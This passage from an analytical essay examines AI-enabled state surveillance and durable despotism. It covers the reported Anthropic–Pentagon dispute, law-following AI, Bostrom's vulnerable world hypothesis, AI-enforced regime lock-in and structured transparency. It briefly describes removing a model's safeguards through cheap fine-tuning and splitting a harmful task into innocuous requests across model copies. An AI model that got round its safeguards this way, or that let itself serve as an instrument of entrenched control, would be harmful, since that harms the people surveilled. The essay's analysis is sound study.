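The agencies are exempt from the general data protection rules but must follow a separate regime written for them, according to *Scope and key definitions*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. British law is stricter about collecting data than about analysing it. A commissioner can ask whether an agency needs a set of travel records, but AI can later combine that set with a dozen other sets and reveal something nobody considered when approving the warrant.

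Overseers also depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully held large amounts of personal data for years. MI5 had known of serious problems with how it stored and deleted the data, but did not tell the commissioner promptly. AI will give overseers more to inspect. Computer Weekly reports that Brian Leveson, then Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said AI was "transforming our public authorities" and described it as a growing challenge. Inspectors could use AI to examine the agencies' logs, but only if the agencies have to keep complete ones.

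### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon accepted these restrictions at first, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

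That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. If Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that would treat the company as a danger to national security and could shut it out of military work. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

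Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. Anthropic told CBS News that the Pentagon's final wording would have let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". When Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February, he pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The two sides could therefore agree that mass surveillance was illegal but disagree about whether using AI to combine purchased records counted as mass surveillance.

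On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth said Anthropic's real aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He then designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. One of his officials argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to that use. On 4 March the same official emailed Amodei about a draft agreement, saying "we are very close here."

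Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She found no dispute that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model it had already delivered, and noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin struck down one of the designations and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

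On 25 September a court of appeals in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader law, passed in 2018. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to stop it working, whatever their motive. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use old versions forever. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage rather than restrictions that a supplier states openly.

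On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear it, since the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the second designation remains in force.

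### May a company refuse an elected government?

Voters elected the president, not Amodei. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Katsas wrote that in a republic the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Christiano's account of democracy supports this, because a company that sets military policy gives its executives a much greater say than other citizens. Lazar's worry about Northpointe, whose chief executive could change bail decisions across the country, also applies to Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a technology the military depends on. A company with that power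 could use it for worse ends, such as refusing to let tax inspectors use its AI to investigate its own investors.

In the company's favour, refusing to sell something is different from governing. Anthropic could decline to provide a tool for surveillance, but it could not forbid the Pentagon to watch anyone. An elected government's right to make laws does not oblige every business to help with whatever those laws fail to prohibit. If the government needs to compel a supplier, it can use a statute such as the Defense Production Act and defend that decision in court. Allowing "all lawful uses" also lets the department that wants to act be the first to judge what is lawful. As AI replaces officials and soldiers who might refuse an order, its makers may be among the few people left whose cooperation a government needs.

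The company's case is strong when it states its limits in advance and the government can buy from someone else, but weaker when it is the only supplier or keeps the power to interrupt an operation. Lin and Katsas disagree largely about whether Anthropic had that power. Neither view justifies using a security law to punish a company for its opinions, and even Katsas's majority denied that this had happened.

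Even if a company has a right to refuse, a contract is not a good way to protect the public. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contract, and that the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract, so they probably could not sue if the Pentagon broke it. The company can also give way, as Anthropic did on most of its original restrictions, or lose the work to a rival. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified systems the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum.

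A government still loses something when it replaces a good model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), some officials privately wanted to keep Claude for warfare and cyber defence. A supplier's refusal can therefore delay a government and draw public attention to a gap in the law, but only Congress can close that gap for every supplier at once.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

A model could be built to refuse illegal orders, whatever its maker's contract allows. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. An agent would be loyal to the people it works for, but only within a broad set of laws that it must obey, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls agents without such limits "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed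 by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

Earlier legal scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, and that future agents could look up new statutes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Their proposal to build agents that obey the law matters most in government. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of liability does little to stop them from using an agent that breaks the law.

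If the law is the standard, a company doesn't have to decide what is right. But an agent that followed current US law could still combine purchased location records, since no federal statute clearly forbids it. In Hungary, it would have had to decide whether EU law overrode a new national statute. A government can also abuse the law, as Hitler's did when parliament gave his cabinet the power to legislate. An agent could treat the constitution as higher than such a statute. But if the government also controls the constitutional court, the agent must either accept that court's rulings or rely on its own reading of the constitution.

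Some developers have adopted principles that go beyond legality. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic also acknowledges that laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a guide to how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. The 2025 version rules out using them for persecution or mass surveillance.

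These principles cover abuses that the law permits, but they let a private company define legitimacy. The signs Anthropic lists can also mislead, because a lawful police investigation needs secrecy, while people organising against a dictator may have to act secretly and illegally. Reasonable people disagree about whether an emergency decree defends democracy or attacks it, but a model deployed in thousands of offices would apply the same answer in all of them.

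A model may not have enough information to identify what it is helping with. An official who wants a list of protesters could ask one copy of the model to match usernames, another to find addresses and a third to plan an efficient route between them. Each request might look ordinary. A model that refused all such requests would also fail officials looking for a missing child. Having the model stop and refer doubtful cases to a judge or inspector outside the agency would partly address the problem, and would be safer than letting it act on its own judgment.

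A model's refusals are also easy to remove. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a government that has its own copy of a model can keep trying. It can also choose a model that refuses less often. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, so it would probably notice one that often refused orders. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general models, so the company can train specialised ones differently.

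O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to require AI agents to be law-following, so that a government could not lawfully buy one that isn't. Outside testers would need access to the version officials use, because a developer could publish excellent principles for a model that the police don't use.

### Limits on an unwilling government

We can judge how much each limit depends on the government's goodwill by asking who would discover a breach and how the government could get around the limit.

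| Limit | Who could discover a breach | How the government could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Courts and regulators that approve or review each use | Call the surveillance national security, or act before anyone enforces the ban |
| **Court rulings** | People who learn that the police watched them | Keep the surveillance secret, or ignore the judgment |
| **Intelligence oversight** | Inspectors with access to secret files | Withhold or fail to record what they need |
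| **Company contracts** | Mostly the agency itself | Change supplier, or put pressure on the company |
| **AI that refuses** | Testers with access to the deployed model | Retrain the model or replace it |

Contracts and refusals built into AI systems depend most on the government's goodwill, because the government can usually get around them without openly breaking a law. Intelligence oversight also depends on goodwill, unless inspectors can search an agency's systems without its help. Laws enforced by independent courts depend on it least, because a regulator or someone who was harmed can bring a case against the government's wishes. But a judgment works only if officials obey it, which Russian officials did not do.

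Limits on collecting data are harder for a later government to get around than limits on using it. If Congress had banned agencies from buying location records, a later government that wanted to track its critics would have had to repeal or break the ban and then build up the records, which takes time and is hard to hide. If the agencies already hold years of records, a government only has to let an AI system search them.

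## Could AI make a despotism permanent, and could the threat of catastrophe justify that risk?

When legal limits on a government fail, people can still hope to outlast it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, studied the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and found that the median regime lasted 14 years. If the risk of falling were constant, that median would imply a risk of about 5% a year. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need an annual risk of about 0.07%.

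Advanced AI could help make a despotism permanent by blocking the ways autocracies have ended in the past. But a government with too little control might fail to stop someone from using a new technology to kill millions. Measures against either danger can make the other worse.

### How autocracies have ended

Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from. In Iran, for example, one regime ended when clerics replaced the Shah in 1979, but the clerics' regime survived its first leader's death. When a dictator lost power, the regime ended only about 45% of the time. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy.

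A country can therefore stay despotic for much longer than any one regime lasts. AI could prolong despotism even if the regime that installed the system fell, because the next regime could take over the cameras and records. When the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, they reportedly seized devices that the US military had used to identify Afghans by their irises and fingerprints.

Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32 and foreign intervention removed 16. AI could expose plots by reading officers' messages, and automated forces would leave plotters with fewer units to win over. But plotters would need fewer helpers, perhaps only the engineer who decides whose orders the machines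 accept. A ruler could divide that power among several people, but they might then combine against the ruler.

Using AI to rule without colleagues would not always make a dictator's regime last longer. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, report that concentrating power in one person helps military-led regimes last longer but shortens the life of party-led ones.

Revolts have become a more common way for autocracies to end as coups have declined, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. This is partly because military regimes, which are especially prone to coups, fell from 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to under 10% when the article appeared. AI would probably help autocrats more against revolts than against coups, by helping the police find organisers early and by replacing soldiers who might refuse to fire.

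AI would offer a despotism less protection against defeat in war. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, Idi Amin's in Uganda and the Khmer Rouge's in Cambodia. A regime could use AI to defend itself, but its enemies would have AI too.

The effect of economic failure is harder to measure. Adam Przeworski and colleagues concluded in an influential study that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that the study counted a dictatorship as ended only when democracy followed, so it showed only that crises do not bring democracy. A crisis could still replace one dictatorship with another. AI that earned revenue without workers would protect a regime from strikes and unemployment, but not from losing its foreign supply of computer chips.

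How a regime ends also affects what follows. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgents or invasion gave way to democracy, compared with almost three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Rulers who fear what comes after a peaceful exit have reason to resist it. Of the dictators who ruled without a strong party or army to restrain them, 69% faced exile, prison or death after losing power. AI that made such rulers more secure could remove any reason they had to negotiate an exit.

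### Caplan and the problem of succession

Death ends even a secure dictator's rule. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the typical causes of a totalitarian state's fall. The economist Bryan Caplan made succession central to "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Caplan defines totalitarian regimes as those that use terror, an official ideology and control of the economy to remake human nature. Authoritarian regimes are less ambitious and have often lasted. He mostly concludes that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century fell because of luck, not because such regimes cannot last. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition and might have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and were most secure while millions of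 their people starved.

Their successors were less committed. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985 and began moderate reforms that led to the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Caplan thinks senior officials lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this comparison by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but then it falls behind its rivals and may become weak enough to conquer.

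A single world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its future leaders would have no better society to admire. Caplan therefore fears political unification more than surveillance. He points out that after Stalin's death, Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so better monitoring of the public would have added little. He worries more about technologies that could solve the succession problem, such as brain scans that expose secret sceptics in the ruling party, genetic selection for obedience, and treatments that stop leaders from ageing. AI that searched officials' private messages for signs of doubt would be a cruder version of the brain scan.

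Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000 at 5%. If the number of countries does not fall, his estimate is 0.1%, and if it falls to one, 25%. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state, since

0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 5%

He admits that the numbers are guesswork, and gives them so that other people can say exactly where they disagree.

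Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested to him that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others, but Caplan replied that modern communications would stop that country from keeping the technology to itself for long enough. Whether Caplan is right depends on how fast AI improves. A six-month lead means little if progress is slow, but could be decisive if the leading country's AI is rapidly designing better AI.

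### Preserving a regime's goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could preserve an institution's goals for a very long time after its founders died. The philosopher William MacAskill develops their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Both works use "lock-in" to mean an event that greatly narrows how the future could turn out, even if society keeps changing afterwards.

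MacAskill imagines a dominant world power that wants to keep one constitution forever. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives the system control over the police and army, or builds military and police robots that obey it. The world power stores copies of the system in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. If later versions learn new things and begin to drift, officials can reload the original and have it check the later ones. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than relying on the Supreme Court.

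Two countries could also use this method to bind each other to a treaty, by building their armies' AI to enforce it. So the method has peaceful uses, and it could preserve good arrangements as well as bad ones.

Other technologies would make rulers themselves more durable. MacAskill suggests that Stalin could have staffed the whole government with AI copies of his personality if he had been able to make them. Rulers might also design future people, or the AI systems that outnumber them, to support the regime. Such a regime would not need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. Everyone would perceive it as legitimate, but it would fail Bernard Williams's test because it would have created the acceptance it used to justify itself.

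None of this has to exist when a regime takes power. MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for only ten years but uses that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the government's chance of losing power stays at 10% in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which would last 10,230 years in total, but it will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

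### Obstacles to a permanent regime

Most of this argument depends on engineers being able to give an AI system a goal and confirm that the system will keep it. Nobody can yet do that reliably, and a dictator would have the same difficulty. The ruler would also have to accept being bound by the system. Dictators tend to change the rules when it suits them, and one who gave control of the army to an incorruptible AI enforcer could no longer do so.

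Members of the ruling group would also have to agree on what the system should enforce. Stalin's colleagues fought over his position after he died, and they would have had more to fight over if the winner could have set Soviet policy permanently. A ruling group is most likely to split before it installs the system, so outsiders would probably have their best chance to stop it then.

Rivalry between states is a stronger obstacle to permanent despotism. A regime that locks itself into bad policies may lose to one that can learn. MacAskill answers that competition could end if one country became dominant, or if technology made defence so much easier than attack that even weak regimes could hold their territory indefinitely. Both are possible, but in the second case a regime would control only its own territory.

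Closed regimes also make terrible mistakes, because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such mistakes often do not bring down the regime. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to transform the Chinese economy, starved about 30 million people by Caplan's figure, and Mao stayed in power until he died. Mistakes threaten a regime mainly when someone can exploit them, so they are a weaker safeguard against permanent despotism than rivalry, and depend partly on it.

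Claims that a regime is permanent have a poor record. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years. Even Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, calls his own earlier discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, though that would not help anyone living before then. Predictions that a dictatorship will soon collapse have often failed too. Many observers expected North Korea to fall in the 1990s, and the Kim family still rules it.

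A despotism can be a disaster without being permanent, and the evidence gives more reason to fear one that lasts for centuries than one that lasts forever. To have an even chance of lasting 200 years, a regime would need an annual risk of collapse of about 0.35%, a fourteenth of the historical average. The risk for monarchies is already about 2%, according to Geddes and colleagues, so AI would have to reduce it only about sixfold. That could happen without immortal rulers or a world government.

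### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom is best known in this debate for the opposite worry. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

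Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Other physicists would have discovered the secret sooner or later. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, that would have been enough people to destroy hundreds.

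Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make governments cooperate, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

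He describes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance of the public would not help equally against them all.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Would watching everyone prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1: easy mass destruction** | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials | Perhaps, if the police can see the preparations and act in time |
| **Type 2a: dangerous incentives for the powerful** | A country can destroy its rival safely by striking first | No, because governments do the damage |
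| **Type 2b: dangerous incentives for everyone** | Global warming is several times more severe than it is | Only if governments agree on rules to enforce |
| **Type 0: hidden danger** | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | No, because nobody recognises the danger |

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer system. AI examines what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces unless an investigation needs them. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, covering everyone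 would cost less than 1% of world income.

Bostrom calls this device a "freedom tag", a name that sounds like propaganda, but he does not simply recommend it. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says little about the dangers of surveillance and world governance because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, complains that critics often overlook these qualifications, and quotes his statement that the strength of the case depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

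He does expect that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions. That seems right, but in Simmons's terms, necessity could justify running such a system without giving whoever ran it a right to rule.

### Would watching everyone work?

The panopticon is designed for Type 1, and even there it would have to be almost perfect. The difficulty is that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet. Suppose 10,000 people would use it, a little over one in a million. Suppose also that the number of successful attacks needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to show why reducing the number of would-be attackers helps so little.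 Halving it would prevent only about

log₁₀(2) / 4 ≈ 7.5%

of catastrophes. The same calculation is discouraging for surveillance. If the system stopped 99% of attackers, 100 would still succeed, and that would be enough for a catastrophe in half of the cases. For an engineered disease that could kill billions after one release, stopping 9,999 attackers out of 10,000 would not be enough.

The system would also have to recognise the preparations. Spotting someone who is building a weapon is easier than predicting who will become an opponent, but among eight billion people even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms. If the weapon took an afternoon to make from kitchen supplies, the police might have only minutes to intervene. Bostrom notes that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to exist before anyone invented the technology. People would then have to accept the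 surveillance without knowing whether the threat was real.

Governments have caused some of the danger. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, as Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba recount in the book that contains Caplan's chapter. The treaty had no inspection system. Soviet surveillance of citizens did not prevent the programme, and a government that watches everyone can exempt its own laboratories.

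Narrower measures would suit some threats better. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Closer checks on a few hundred laboratory staff might therefore have achieved more than cameras on every citizen. Bostrom suggests such checks for some biology laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that the public could not buy machines to make their own. More generally, he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better detection of disease outbreaks.

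These measures also have drawbacks. Nouri and Chyba point out that infectious diseases kill about 14 million people a year, so rules that hindered medical research to prevent hypothetical attacks could cause many deaths. Bostrom adds that controlling materials does not work if they are already everywhere, like glass and batteries. Narrower measures therefore cannot replace universal surveillance against every imaginable technology, but they address the dangers scientists can already identify and require much less power over everyone else.

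### Do governments give up emergency powers?

Some emergency powers outlast the emergency that justified them. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 because of the war and abolished them in 1952, after a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a police officer and judges criticised the police for routinely demanding cards. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, but first wrote versions of several of the powers into ordinary law. These were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and made them permanent in 2021. Egypt's government kept emergency law in force from the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 until 2012, a year after his successor fell.

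In Britain the war had clearly ended, and judges and voters could put pressure on the government. Neither condition would hold for surveillance against black balls. Bostrom says the world remains permanently vulnerable if nobody can develop a defence against an easily made weapon, so the emergency would have no natural end. If 50 years passed without a catastrophe, it would be hard to tell whether the surveillance had prevented one, as supporters would say, or there had never been a threat, as critics would say. The surveillance could also weaken the opponents whose pressure would be needed to end it.

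A worldwide system would be even harder to end. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to create a world government, which might then become totalitarian. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes a related criticism of MacAskill, who in an earlier book wanted to prevent any set of values from taking over too soon. Hanson says this would require a central power strong enough to hold back change and limit competition, and that creating one would itself be a step towards lock-in.

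### Three guesses

A short calculation shows how much the case for universal surveillance depends on guesswork. Let c be the chance of catastrophe without it, s the share of that risk it would prevent, and d the chance it would add of a lasting despotism. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance reduces the overall danger only when

c × s > d

The following figures are invented, except that the last row takes its 25% from Caplan's estimate for a world with a single government.

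| Chance of catastrophe (c) | Share prevented (s) | Added chance of lasting despotism (d) | Effect on the combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | Falls by 3 percentage points |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | Rises by 1.5 points |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | Rises by 1 point |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | Rises by 20 points |

Changing any one of the guesses can reverse the conclusion. Bostrom argues that the case for surveillance grows with the probability of his hypothesis, but that probability affects only c. Someone could be sure that a black ball is coming and still oppose the panopticon because they think it would stop too few attackers or be too likely to produce a tyranny.

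People can reasonably disagree about how bad the outcomes are. After a catastrophe that killed 15% of humanity, the survivors might rebuild a free society within a few generations. A despotism that lasted 1,000 years would leave nobody that chance, and Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. Others would much rather live under a dictator than die. If lasting despotism is twice as bad as the catastrophe, c × s has to exceed 2 × d, and the example in the first row then reduces the danger only slightly.

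The figure for c should be the risk that remains after narrower measures. If laboratory checks and control of DNA orders cut that risk from 10% to 4%, surveillance that prevented half of the remainder would lower it by only two more percentage points. If d is 2%, surveillance would be no improvement, and it would also take away everyone's privacy.

On the other hand, d should exclude despotism that would have happened anyway. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, governments respond to the destruction of several cities with informers, constant monitoring and executions on the spot. A free society that suffers a catastrophe may not stay free, so preventing catastrophes also prevents some despotism. This is a good reason to take moderate precautions early, but the argument supports the panopticon only if it would be less dangerous than the government people would accept in a panic.

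### Answering a question without seeing the data

The conflict would be less severe if a government could detect dangerous acts without learning much else about people. Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency, a 2020 paper by Andrew Trask and colleagues, proposed a general approach to this. Structured transparency means arranging a system so that particular people can learn particular facts, for agreed purposes, and nothing more. Similarly, a sniffer dog lets a guard find out whether a suitcase contains explosives without seeing what else is in it.

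Trask and colleagues want to avoid two weaknesses of ordinary data sharing. People often have to reveal more than the question requires. For example, someone who shows a barman a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their address. Whoever receives the information can also copy it and use it for something else.

An FBI investigation shows how the approach might work. While looking for two men who had robbed a series of rural banks, the FBI obtained records of every phone that had been near each of several banks around the time it was robbed. The lists held more than 150,000 numbers, almost all belonging to innocent people, and the FBI compared them to find phones that appeared repeatedly. In 2014 the computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum described how investigators could make this comparison while the numbers stayed encrypted, and learn only the few that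 appeared on more than one list.

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. In this example, the lists must stay hidden during the comparison, and the answer must not let the police work out anything about the other phones. Somebody must be able to check that the phone companies supplied genuine records and that the computer performed the agreed comparison. Finally, rules must specify who can approve a search or change what the system looks for.

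To guard against biological weapons, such a system could compare orders from many DNA suppliers and alert an inspector only if one customer had bought the parts of a dangerous virus separately, without revealing anyone else's research. Health officials could also track a new disease using statistics designed to hide each person's data, but that technique would be useless for finding an attacker because it prevents anyone from singling out an individual.

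Encryption cannot determine which questions a government should be allowed to ask. The same method that finds a phone near three bank robberies can find one near three opposition rallies. A vague question, such as who is behaving suspiciously, would also expose many more people than a precise one. Yet the first signs of an unfamiliar technology might be too vague for a government to ask a precise question. The method also cannot protect people from false records or from an official who copies the answer.

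Splitting control would help. For example, a court, a parliamentary committee, a privacy regulator, the police and an independent scientific body could each hold one part of a digital key, and the system would accept a new question only if three of them agreed. This would protect people as long as at least three of the five would refuse an abusive request. A government that gained control of any three could ask for a list of its critics, and the system would already be connected to the records needed to produce one.

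## How should uncertainty about future society bear on decisions made now?

A government deciding whether to connect its records cannot know who will control them in 20 years, or what AI will be able to do with them by then. One way to decide anyway is to forecast what will happen and choose the policy that suits the forecast, but this approach is only as good as the forecast.

### The record of the forecasters

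Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94%.

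Forecasts can also change abruptly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's expectations had barely moved. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before that, even the group member who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

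The forecast changed mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on how fast Anthropic was advancing. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI progress was already about 1.7 times as fast as before. Under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. A prediction that changes this much in three months is a poor basis for a law meant to last decades. But the errors have mostly been underestimates of the speed of progress, so they give no reason to assume that there is plenty of time.

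Even if we could perfectly forecast what AI will be able to do, we would still not know who will control it or what courts, voters and soldiers will let them do. Todd points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Bullock and colleagues cite Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run effects. A new ability takes time to change a society because organisations have to retrain staff, replace old systems and win people's trust. Its effects can also be hard to predict, as Uber was for most people who saw the first iPhone.

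Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to borders because both happen slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. The study was small, and the forecasters had little time to think. Predicting whether a stable democracy will still be a democracy in 25 years may be more like predicting changes to borders, because change is rare and its causes are hard to see in advance.

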